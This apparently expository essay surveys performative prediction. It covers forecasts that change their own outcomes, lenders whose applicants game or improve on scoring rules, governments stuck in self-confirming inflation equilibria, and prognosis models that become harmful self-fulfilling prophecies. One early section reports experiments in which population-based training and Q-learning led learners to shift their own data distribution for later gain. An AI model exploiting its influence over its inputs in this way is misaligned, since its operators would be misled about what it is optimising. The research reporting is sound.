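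Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless see retraining and no-regret learning as potentially safer than optimising the score, because the resulting forecasts are honest and the procedure doesn't select among them to serve a goal. In the concert example, a forecast of 1/2 had the highest loss, but it is more useful than a forecast of 1 to a reader who wants to know the odds. Whether a forecaster should know its own influence depends partly on what its owner wants it to do with that knowledge.

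*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a related problem, in which experts forecast the result of each available action and a decision maker then chooses an action based on the forecasts. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the decision maker cannot rely on a single expert's forecasts to identify the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that using several experts in zero-sum competition can overcome this limitation.

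### Whether training discovers the influence

A forecaster that could lower its loss by shifting its data may never learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to see which training methods lead a learner to shift its data. In one test, a learner makes two numerical predictions at each step, and the best value for both is 0. But if the second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first target stops varying at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make its next task easier.

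Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted 0 and did not shift their data. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often began to shift their own data, even though the performance measure had not changed.

The concert example shows how this can happen without anyone learning $s$. Imagine newspapers in twenty similar towns, each with its own forecast, where the least accurate regularly copy the most accurate. At $s=0.6$, a newspaper that prints 0.7 has a lower loss than one that prints 0.5, so others copy it, and small variations move the group's forecasts towards 0 or 1. Selection finds the optimum much as model-free search would, without any newspaper working out why its forecast does well.

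The other test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should always have defected. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action from experience, also did so in three of five runs, with agents cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

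The Q-learning agents cooperated because they misestimated rewards from their own data. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees the reward for cooperating after it has cooperated, and the reward for defecting after it has defected. Cooperation then appears to yield about as much as defection, although it yields half a point less in any given round. Because their causal model was wrong about the immediate effect of their actions, the agents got more reward over time than they would have with accurate estimates.

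Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. The simulated readers would have drifted under any recommender, so the result is about how fast and how far they drifted. It is not evidence that real readers respond this way.

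To fix this, they tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner receives the delayed benefit of its influence. This restored nearly normal behaviour in the two small tests but did not work well in the recommender. It could not work for the concert, because the forecast affects the same night's sales, so the newspaper would collect its gain before moving to the next town.

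## A lender whose applicants adapt to its score

A small lender publishes its rule for granting loans. Applicants get 10 points for each month's pay they have in savings and 10 points for each credit card, and anyone with at least 60 points gets a loan. In the lender's records, people with more savings repaid more often, and so did people with more cards. Suppose savings help people repay, because they cover an instalment in a bad month, while cards are only a sign that someone is careful with money.

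An applicant with one month's savings and three cards has 40 points. The loan is worth 100 units of effort to her. Saving another month's pay would take 40 units, and opening another card would take 10. She opens two cards, using 20 units, and gets the loan. Her probability of repaying stays at 0.6, so she has gamed the rule. If the lender ignored cards and required three months' savings, she would use 80 units to save two more months' pay. If each month's savings adds 0.05 to her probability of repaying, it would rise to 0.7, which is an improvement. If the lender required four months' savings, she would do nothing, because the 120 units needed exceed what the loan is worth to her.

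Strategic classification is the study of rules that people respond to in this way. In the standard model, an applicant with features $x$ knows the rule $f$ and changes her features to

$$x^f\in\arg\max_{x'}\ \{\gamma f(x')-c(x,x')\},$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, $\gamma$ is the value of the loan to her, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of the change.

The lender can still give cards some weight. If a card earned 2 points and the cutoff were 36, the applicant would still need 20 more points, but each point would cost 5 through cards and 4 through savings, so she would save. This works only because the lender can weight the two features separately. If saving and gaming raised the same recorded figure, the lender could encourage saving only if it cost less than gaming, a limit that *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) takes from earlier work. The lender also has to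 know that savings affect repayment and cards do not, although both predict it equally well.

### A simulation based on credit records

*Performative Prediction* includes a simulation of a lender that retrains its model as its applicants adapt. The simulation uses data on 18,357 real people, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. Each person has ten features, and the simulated applicants can alter three: the share of available credit they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. The lender predicts default with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

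Applicants want the lowest predicted risk they can get, and the cost of a change grows with its square. Their best response is to shift the alterable features $x_S$ in proportion to the weights $\theta_S$ that the lender puts on them:

$$x_S'=x_S-\varepsilon\,\theta_S.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the response. At $\varepsilon=1$, a weight of 0.5 on a feature leads every applicant to lower that feature by half a standard deviation. These changes are all gaming, because the simulation leaves each person's outcome unchanged.

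Repeated retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the score, but diverged when they responded strongly. The convergence condition from the newspaper example held only for the weakest response tested, $\varepsilon=0.01$. In another version, the lender took a single gradient step each round. None of the tested responses met the convergence condition for that version, but retraining still settled when the response was weak. The conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary in practice.

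The simulated lender never estimated $\varepsilon$ or worked out which features people could alter. There were also no causes of repayment for it to learn, since changing the features did not affect repayment. The gaming was mild, too. Every applicant shifted by the same amount, so their ranking stayed the same, and a lender that knew $\varepsilon$ could have undone the effect by adding a constant to every score. The simulation provides evidence about retraining, but it can't show how real borrowers respond because a formula generated the applicants' responses.

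### Designing a rule that raises repayment

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, considered a lender that wants its rule to make people more likely to repay. They define the improvement that a rule $f$ brings about as

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y\text{ after people respond to }f]-\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome the lender wants to raise. This is a causal effect, with exposure to the rule as the treatment.

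Suppose half the lender's customers have savings, and 80% of them pay their bills on time, compared with 40% of those without savings, so the average is 60%. Savings may help people pay on time, or paying on time may help people save by sparing them late fees. The lender's records are the same in both cases. Now the lender offers a reward for having savings that is large enough for everyone to start saving. The share who pay on time will rise to 80% if savings cause people to pay on time, giving $I(f)=0.2$, but will stay at 60% if paying on time causes savings, giving $I(f)=0$.

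Miller, Milli and Hardt imagine a procedure that takes any set of records and any cost function, and either returns a rule with $I(f)>0$ or correctly reports that none exists. They prove that someone who knows which variables are directly linked, but not which way the arrows point, could use the procedure to find the direction of every arrow:

1. Pick a link, such as the one between savings and punctuality, and make punctuality the outcome to be raised.
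2. Choose a cost function that lets people change their savings for free but makes any other change cost more than a rule could ever pay them.
3. Add a second copy of each person's original savings to the records.
4. Ask the procedure for a rule. If it returns one, the arrow runs from savings to punctuality. If it reports that none exists, the arrow runs the other way.
5. Repeat for every other link.

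If punctuality causes savings, no rule can work. A causal graph has no loops, so changing a person's savings cannot affect their punctuality. If savings cause punctuality, the proof assumes that some change in savings would raise average punctuality. The right change may differ from person to person, so the rule rewards people for reaching a target that depends on where they started. The copy preserves this starting point after people change their savings.

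The assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails if a cause affects only the spread of an outcome, not its average. Richens and Everitt also had to exclude this kind of exception.

Many earlier papers avoided causal language by assuming a cost function that is positive only for changes that make applicants better qualified. Miller, Milli and Hardt show that such a function already contains the causal information. In a linear example, checking the cost of raising and lowering each feature is enough to find out which features are causes of qualification and whether each one helps or hurts.

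### How this differs from the theorems about agents

This result depends on feedback. If applicants could not respond, no rule would change repayment, and the lender could rely on correlations, as the apple classifier did with crates from a single packing house. When applicants respond, they intervene on their own features, so the lender needs to know what those interventions do, even if it works in one town and nobody announces a shift.

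The result also concerns a different kind of competence. Richens and Everitt's agent has a fixed goal and must do nearly as well as possible under a huge range of shifts. The rule designer chooses an outcome to raise and succeeds if it rises by any amount. Each success or failure therefore reveals only the direction of one causal arrow, whereas the theorems about agents show that probabilities can be recovered.

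The theorem applies to a procedure that works for every outcome and every cost function, including artificial ones that effectively rule out all changes but one. Real lenders usually design one rule for one outcome. If that rule raises repayment, we can infer little more than that something applicants did in response affects repayment.

The thing that affects repayment may not even be in the rule. In an example by Miller, Milli and Hardt, $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $Z$, and the rule rewards only $Z$. Let $X$ be savings, $Y$ the ability to repay and $Z$ a landlord's reference. Changing them by $a_X$ and $a_Z$ costs

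$$\tfrac12\left(C_{11}a_X^2+2C_{12}a_Xa_Z+C_{22}a_Z^2\right),$$

and with the costs scaled so that $C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2=1$, the improvement is exactly $-C_{12}$. A negative $C_{12}$ means that a good reference is easier to get for someone who is also saving. The rule then raises repayment although references have no effect on it.

A lender could also find a good rule by trial. It could reward savings for a year and check whether the share of bills paid on time rose to 80%. It would learn one causal effect, but might not know why the rule worked. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews work in which a decision maker learns much more by retraining its model. Bechavod and colleagues proved in 2021 that a decision maker who repeatedly refits a linear model can recover the true causal weights, because the changes people make in response to each version act as experiments.

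Miller, Milli and Hardt show that a designer who always succeeds in creating good incentives must have done some causal inference. They say this is not a hardness result, since designing good incentives is no harder than causal inference usually is.

### A lender that wants only accuracy

Some lenders only want to approve people who will repay and refuse people who won't, and don't care whether applicants improve. It seems such a lender should need to know only how applicants respond to its rule, not what causes repayment.

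Suppose a lender judges applicants only by their bank balances, which it sorts into six levels with 100 applicants at each. In its records, the numbers who repay at levels 1 to 6 are 10, 20, 40, 60, 90 and 90. If applicants didn't respond to the rule, the lender would do best to require at least level 4, which gives 470 correct decisions out of 600. But applicants can raise their balance by up to two levels, and will do so if it gets them a loan. They might borrow from relatives for a day, which doesn't improve their ability to repay, or they might save and become as reliable as people who always had that balance.

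| Minimum level | Correct decisions if applicants borrow | Correct decisions if applicants save |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 390 | 450 |
| 5 | 450 | 530 |
| 6 | 470 | 500 |

The lender should require level 6 if applicants borrow and level 5 if they save. In both cases it has the same old records and the same knowledge of who will move and how far. To choose the best rule before trying any, it has to know whether the change in balance affects repayment. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a single feature, the best cutoff for people who improve always lies between the best cutoff for people who don't respond and the best one for people who game the score, as it does here.

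Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, explain the difference as two kinds of shift in the data. When applicants borrow, the link between balance and repayment changes. With a minimum of 5, 300 people end up at level 5, but 200 of them came from levels 3 and 4, so only 190 of the 300 repay, or 63% instead of 90%. When applicants save, 270 of the 300 repay, so the link still holds and only the number of people at each level changes. This second result requires that any causes of repayment the lender can't see are unrelated to the balance.

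To calculate the new figures from its old records and the response function, the lender only needs to know which of the two cases it is in, which is one causal fact and far less than a full causal model. A lender that is free to experiment doesn't need to know this fact at the start, because one season at level 5 would show whether 270 or 190 people repay. It could even try all three cutoffs and keep the best one without knowing why it was best, although it would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse in order to see whether they repay.

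Horowitz and Rosenfeld measured how much accuracy a learner loses by ignoring causes. They used a card fraud dataset and a spam dataset, simulated the responses, and used a fitted function to determine how each outcome changed.

| Method | Accuracy on card fraud | Accuracy on spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Anticipates responses, treats outcomes as fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
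| Anticipates responses and changes in outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |

Knowing how people respond accounted for more than half of the total gain in each dataset. The method that treated outcomes as fixed also gave too high an estimate of its own accuracy on spam, 91.2%. Horowitz and Rosenfeld had included a feature that helped up to a point and then did harm, and this method's rule led people to increase it past that point.

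The full method requires labels marking which features are causes. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately made some of these labels wrong, accuracy fell only slowly as the number of wrong labels rose. With every label wrong, the method still did better on spam than the method that treated outcomes as fixed, and about as well on card fraud. High accuracy on the adapted population is therefore weak evidence that a learner has identified the causes correctly.

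In an artificial test, the method made no progress until Horowitz and Rosenfeld added a bonus for rules that moved people into parts of the feature space where the method had little data. It then reached perfect accuracy.

### When the lender does not know how far applicants will go

The simulated applicants had fixed budgets, but a lender's applicants may suddenly become willing to do more to get a loan, perhaps because other credit has become scarce. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a rule that uses only causes of repayment makes no mistakes whenever applicants' budgets exceed some minimum.

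Suppose people repay exactly when their income plus their luck is at least 50, and luck ranges from −10 to 10. Anyone with an income of 60 or more will certainly repay, and anyone below 40 will certainly default. The lender requires 60. If applicants can raise their income by 20, everyone who starts at 40 or above can reach at least 60 and repays, while everyone below 40 is refused and would have defaulted. If they can raise it by 30, people who start between 30 and 40 also reach 60 and repay. The rule still makes no mistakes, and the lender did not have to know that applicants could now raise their income by more.

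A rule that also rewarded something irrelevant to repayment could fail badly, because applicants might spend their budgets on that instead. The lender has to know that income affects repayment and that an income of 60 is always enough, but it does not need to know the exact response function or the probability of repayment at each income between 40 and 60.

The guarantee assumes that luck has a limited range and that applicants can overcome bad luck by raising their income. If a few borrowers would default at any income, no cutoff could be perfect. Góis and colleagues show that using causal features still limits the damage from a changing population in such cases, but a lender that ignores other features loses any predictive information they contain. Whether to ignore them then depends on how much the population is likely to change.

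### Real applicants

The standard model predicts that if the lender requires level 5, everyone at levels 3 and 4 will move up to 5, leaving those two levels empty. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for such gaps in earlier studies. In 2003, American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates, but the distribution of scores was smooth, with no gap below 620. This evidence isn't conclusive, because lenders may also have used other information and other cutoffs. But restaurant ratings also show no jump at the points where a website rounds them up to the next half star.

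Björkegren and colleagues tested responses more directly in a field experiment in Kenya. Participants used an app that resembled those of digital lenders, and earned a reward if the app predicted that they had a high income. Those who could see the weights in the app's rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who could not often changed it in the wrong direction.

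These departures from the model can keep retraining from settling on a cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with a single feature, if some randomly chosen applicants never respond and the rest follow the standard model, no stable cutoff exists, no matter how few applicants are unresponsive. Any cutoff high enough to deter gaming leaves only unresponsive applicants just below it. Some of them are likely to repay, so the lender would do better on its current data by lowering the cutoff. Once it does, other applicants game the new cutoff, and the lender raises it again.

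They propose instead that each applicant responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The gap then fills in, and stable cutoffs exist again, at least in the sense that no small change would help the lender. The best cutoff is also lower, so creditworthy people spend less to prove themselves. A lender could study individuals to estimate how large these errors are and how much it costs to change features, and then compute the best cutoff before publishing any rule. In this model too, applicants' changes never affect repayment, so the lender needs to know how people behave but not what causes default.

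*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies people who misjudge how much each feature counts, and its user studies support the idea that people do this. Under the rule with 10 points for a month's savings, 2 for a card and a cutoff of 36, an applicant who thought cards earned 4 points would open cards instead of saving, and the lender would refuse her. Under the original rule, someone who greatly underrated cards would save and become a better borrower. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that such mistakes can help or harm the lender. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) treats the evidence against perfectly rational responses as strong enough to base its model on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks.

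The theorem by Miller, Milli and Hardt holds despite most of this criticism. It requires only that people respond approximately as well as they could. If a random half of them did nothing, a rule that raised punctuality by 0.2 would still raise it by 0.1. The criticism affects estimates of accuracy more, because they depend on exactly who responds and by how much. Podimata observes that the field still lacks a concrete application in which anyone could deploy its methods and compare them with alternatives.

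### Whether a feature is a cause

An applicant's bank balance could rise because they saved or because they borrowed for a day, so it makes little sense to ask whether the balance itself is a causal feature. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to sorting observable features into causes and non-causes in general, in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*. People usually change an observable feature indirectly, as when they study or cheat to raise an exam score, and they can't be sure of the result.

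Their model therefore classifies actions instead of features. An unqualified applicant can try to improve, which succeeds with probability $q$, or can dishonestly imitate a qualified person, which the lender detects with probability $\epsilon$. Suppose 80% of qualified people pass the lender's test, as do 40% of those who try to improve and fail. With $q=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, an applicant who cheats gets the loan with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and one who tries to improve gets it with probability $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.6$. If both options take the same money and effort, cheating is the better choice. If the lender detected 30% of cheats, their chance would fall to 0.56, and trying to improve would be better.

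We can restore the distinction between gaming and improvement by adding saving and borrowing to the causal graph as separate variables. Both have an arrow into the balance, but only saving has an arrow into repayment. But the lender sees only the balance, so it cannot reward saving without also rewarding borrowing.

Shrivastava and colleagues avoid sorting features by whether they cause repayment by assuming that the recorded relation between features and repayment still holds after people adapt. In the bank balance example, this means assuming that everyone saves. The method can do without a list of causes only because this assumption already specifies how repayment changes when people change their features.

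That question also remains in the model by Xie and colleagues, because the probability $q$ that effort turns an unqualified applicant into a qualified one is a causal effect. They acknowledge that $q$ is hard to estimate accurately because controlled experiments are expensive.

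## A government whose wrong economic model fits its own data

Repeated retraining can teach a lender which features cause repayment, because each new lending rule acts as an experiment on its applicants. A government that keeps re-estimating its model of the economy may learn much less. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published the standard example in 1977, and Thomas Sargent developed it in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999). In this example, the government settles on a harmful policy, and its model fits all the data the policy produces.

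The example concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Unemployment is

$$U=u^*-\theta\,(y-x)+\text{noise},$$

where $y$ is inflation, $x$ is the inflation the public expects, and $u^*$ is average unemployment when inflation is as expected. Each year the government sets a target, and inflation equals the target plus a small random error. The public works out the target and expects it. Only surprises affect unemployment, so its average is $u^*$ whatever the target, and the best lasting target is zero.

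The government doesn't know this. It believes unemployment depends only on inflation, according to the line $U=a-by$. It fits the line to its records, then chooses the target that would minimise the average of $U^2+y^2$ if the line were correct.

Suppose the records all come from years with the same target $x$. Inflation then varied only by surprise, so the fitted slope $b$ equals $\theta$. The line must pass through the averages, so $a=u^*+\theta x$. Minimising $(a-\theta y)^2+y^2$ gives $y=\theta a/(1+\theta^2)$, and the next target is

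$$x_{\text{new}}=\frac{\theta u^*+\theta^2x}{1+\theta^2}.$$

This equals the old target only when $x=\theta u^*$. With $u^*=5$ and $\theta=1$, each new target is halfway between the old one and 5.

| Current target | Fitted line | Next target | Unemployment the government expects | Unemployment it gets | Loss it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $U=5-y$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 31.3 |
| 2.5 | $U=7.5-y$ | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 | 39.1 |
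| 3.75 | $U=8.75-y$ | 4.375 | 4.375 | 5 | 44.1 |
| 5 | $U=10-y$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The 5% inflation target is performatively stable, but it is a poor choice because its loss is 50, whereas zero inflation would give 25. (All losses here leave out a small constant due to the random errors.) The final line fits every year's figures as well as any line could, and it correctly predicts that a surprise of one point would lower unemployment by one point. But it also predicts that ending inflation for good would raise unemployment to 10% and the loss to 100, when unemployment would stay at 5%. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture based on Sargent's book, traces the error to the assumption that the public's expectations do not depend on the government's policy.

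A government that knew the whole model might also end up at 5% inflation. If the public forms its expectations first and the government cannot commit to a target, it will be tempted to inflate more than people expect whenever they expect less than 5%, and they will foresee this. Kydland and Prescott originally made this point. The inflation rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a government is mistaken or just unable to commit. The false model is to blame only if the government could have kept to a target of zero.

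The outcome also depends on how the government fits its model. If it predicts inflation from unemployment and then solves the fitted line for unemployment, it attributes all the variation in unemployment to inflation. When surprises in inflation and other shocks to unemployment are equally large, it concludes that one point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. It then settles at 10% inflation and a loss of 125.

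### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

Economists call the outcome at 5% a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defined the idea for games. Each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium. They may be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about those responses too.

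Robert Lucas made a related point in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. Economists often estimated a relation under one policy and used it to recommend another, but people's behaviour depends on the policy, so the relation may change when the government adopts the new one. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates this with a dictator who taxes a peasant's harvest. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. The dictator takes 1 in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war comes half the time, so the peasant expects to keep 1.5 and plants. An economist sees in the records that the high tax raises 4 and the low tax only 1, and recommends the high tax every year. Under that policy the peasant eats the seed, and revenue falls to zero.

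The dictator will soon discover this mistake. Fudenberg and Levine contrast it with a false belief that makes a good policy look bad, which can last because nobody tries the policy. In their example, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. In the agency's records, a country that refuses has a welfare of 0 and one that grants a monopoly has 3 or 6, so the agency keeps insisting on monopolies. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest, and each would have a welfare of 4. The agency never learns this because the two countries never refuse at the same time.

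The government in the inflation example makes both kinds of mistake. At zero inflation, it believes it can trade higher inflation for lower unemployment, so it makes the mistake of raising inflation, and unemployment doesn't fall. That should count against the belief, but the government fits a new line to the new years alone, so it concludes that the line has shifted. At 5% inflation, the same belief keeps it from trying zero.

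### Whether the error would last

A government that kept its old records would do better. Suppose the random errors in inflation have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the government pools equal numbers of years at targets of 0% and 2.5%. Most of the variation in inflation then comes from the change of target, which had no effect on unemployment. The fitted slope falls from 1 to about 0.05, and a government using this line would choose a target of about 0.3%. The steady climb to 5% happens only if the government discards the data from its earlier policies.

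The government could also experiment by holding inflation at zero for a few years. But its line predicts that this would double its loss during the trial. It would have to doubt the line and care enough about later years to take the risk. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that impatient decision makers can keep a self-confirming error indefinitely. Patient ones experiment more and tend to learn how others respond to a new move, though they can still hold false beliefs about what would happen two or more moves away from their usual play.

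Experiments are less useful if no version of the model is correct. The government's line has a single slope, but unexpected inflation lowers unemployment and a lasting change in inflation does not. If the government announces a target each year that varies randomly around its preferred level, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the fitted slope is one half and the preferred level settles at 2.5%. That slope is wrong for both surprises and lasting changes. If the target varies three times as much, the slope is 0.1 and the preferred level is 0.5%. The policy improves, but the line is still wrong, and its slope depends on how much the government experiments.

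Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general theory of agents whose models exclude the truth, and use this inflation model as one of their examples. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the data from those actions as well as its model allows. The best-fitting version $m$ of the model minimises

$$K(\sigma,m)=\sum_a\sigma(a)\sum_y Q(y\mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q(y\mid a)}{Q_m(y\mid a)},$$

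where $\sigma(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$, $Q$ gives the true probabilities of each result $y$, and $Q_m$ gives the probabilities according to version $m$. Actions that the agent never takes have no weight, so beliefs about them are constrained only by the model itself. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. When the model does include the truth, the result is a self-confirming equilibrium in the original sense, but macroeconomists often use that term for both cases.

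*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a worker who overestimates her ability. Suppose her average output is 1.5 times the sum of her ability and her effort $e$, and her payoff is her output minus $e^2/2$, so her best effort is 1.5. Her ability is 1, but she is certain it is 2, and she tries to learn the multiplier from her output. She ends up believing that the multiplier is 1 and chooses an effort of 1. She expects an output of $1\times(2+1)=3$ and gets $1.5\times(1+1)=3$. If she worked at the best level for a month, she would produce 3.75, conclude that the multiplier was about 1.07, and go back to working less.

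Esponda and Pouzo also describe a monopolist who keeps trying two prices but never learns the true demand. On average he sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, but he considers only demand lines that are too flat to fit both figures. In equilibrium he charges 10 about once in 36 periods, and each time he expects to sell about 7 units.

A more open-minded monopolist would notice the poor fit and look for another model. *Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies which wrong models survive when people can switch, using generations of agents who each fit their models to data from the generation before. The government would have less reason to switch than the monopolist, since its line fits perfectly as long as its target stays at 5%.

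### Escapes from high inflation

A government can also leave 5% inflation by accident. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) models a government that re-estimates its line every period, gives recent data more weight, and acts on the latest estimate. On average, its estimates move towards the self-confirming ones. But an unusual run of shocks can make the fitted slope slightly smaller, which leads the government to lower its target. Inflation then falls without raising average unemployment, so the next slope is smaller still. Inflation soon drops to near zero, and in the simplest version the government comes to believe that inflation has no effect on unemployment. Once the target is steady again, only surprises move inflation, so the trade-off reappears in the data and inflation gradually returns to 5%.

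Cho and colleagues call the usual state an "experimentation trap". The government would have to vary inflation to learn that there is no lasting trade-off, but it doesn't want to until it has learned something close to this. A typical escape needs a run of shocks that push its estimates in the same direction. Escapes recur if the government discounts old data at a constant rate, and the average wait for one grows exponentially as it discounts less. In their simulations, an escape always came eventually. Escapes were more frequent when the government's model included past inflation and unemployment. The government then still saw a short-run trade-off but correctly concluded that there was no long-run one.

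According to *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, a government that thinks the coefficients of its Phillips curve are constant will eventually converge to a self-confirming equilibrium. It can still escape before then, and its return is slow because each new year has less weight in its estimates. QuantEcon simulated 500 governments that started at the 5% equilibrium and weighted all years equally. After 20,000 periods, 85% of them were more than a percentage point away from it. Escape also depends on how the government fits its line. None of the governments that predicted inflation from unemployment had moved more than a point from their own equilibrium of 10%, because changes in the inflation target do not affect the slope when the line is fitted in that direction.

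American inflation rose in the 1970s and fell sharply in the early 1980s under Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. Sargent, Williams and Zha estimate that the Fed's changing beliefs about the trade-off can account for both. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* also explains this history by policymakers' beliefs, but its self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation. In its model, inflation rises when policymakers underestimate $u^*$ and how long inflation lasts. Models with such different equilibria can explain the same events, so the events are weak evidence that the United States was ever in the trap.

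QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reproduces a 2025 argument by Sargent and Williams about the Fed's slow response to inflation after the pandemic. If a central bank always raises interest rates promptly, bursts of inflation fade quickly. The bank may conclude that they would fade without rate increases and respond too little to the next one. In a simulation, a Fed that kept its beliefs from 2000 would have raised rates above 4% before the real Fed began raising them. Changed beliefs could therefore explain the delay, though the simulation doesn't establish that they caused it. According to the lecture, other economists attribute the policy to government finances.

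### The premise that fails

The necessity theorems assume that the agent has low regret. The government at 5% inflation doesn't, since its regret is 25, half its total loss. It thinks its regret is zero because it judges every other target by its fitted line. A lasting change in its target also moves the true relation between inflation and unemployment. An observer could still infer the government's beliefs by changing its goal. If it cared only about unemployment, it would choose 10% inflation because its line predicts no unemployment there, but unemployment would stay at 5%.

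Choosing the best target would not prove that the government had an accurate model either. During an escape in the simplest version, it chooses roughly the best lasting target while wrongly believing that even surprise inflation has no effect on unemployment. An announced shift could expose this error. Suppose everyone has already signed next year's contracts expecting zero inflation, and we judge the government on that year alone. The best choice is then 2.5% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 2.5% and gives a loss of 12.5. A government that thought inflation never affected unemployment would choose zero inflation and have a loss of 25. A government could choose well both in that year and when setting a lasting target, without trying either first, only if it knew that surprise inflation lowers unemployment and expected inflation does not.

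## Hospital prognoses, school dropout warnings and search rankings

A hospital that uses forecasts to decide whom to treat can make much the same mistake as the government at 5% inflation. Suppose it gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer. Six months later, 70% of those with slow-growing tumours are alive, and 40% of those with fast-growing ones. A model trained on these records predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate. The hospital then limits radiotherapy to patients with a good forecast, to spare the others the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, and only 20% of patients who have them survive six months without it. Patients with slow-growing tumours still get the treatment, although they would live just as long without it.

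This case, apart from the numbers, comes from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often judge a prognosis model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. With equal numbers of both kinds of tumour, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 once the hospital uses the model, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more of every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours die.

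Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays level or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good forecasts. They prove that the model is then both self-fulfilling and harmful if the treatment would have helped the patients who lose it and does not harm the others, however accurate the model was on the old records. In their simulations, a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

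A falling AUC can be good news. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors start giving the high-risk patients a drug that lowers their rate to 20%. The two groups are now harder to tell apart, so with equal numbers in each the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would bring the heart attacks back. What a change in AUC means depends on whom doctors treated before:

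| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies only if there are two groups of patients and their proportions stay the same.

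A calibration check would have exposed the harm to the cancer patients, because the model forecasts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far. A hospital that withdrew radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours would keep its forecasts calibrated and spare those patients the side effects. The proof also assumes a single feature with two values. In a real hospital, patients with the same forecast may differ, and a change of treatment could save some and kill others without changing the average survival rate.

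The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The new model forecasts 20% for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct, and the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy, so the model is performatively stable. From then on, the hospital's records look exactly like those of a hospital where fast-growing tumours kill 80% of patients with or without radiotherapy. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated and have a good AUC, yet contain no information about how radiotherapy would affect the patients who no longer get it.

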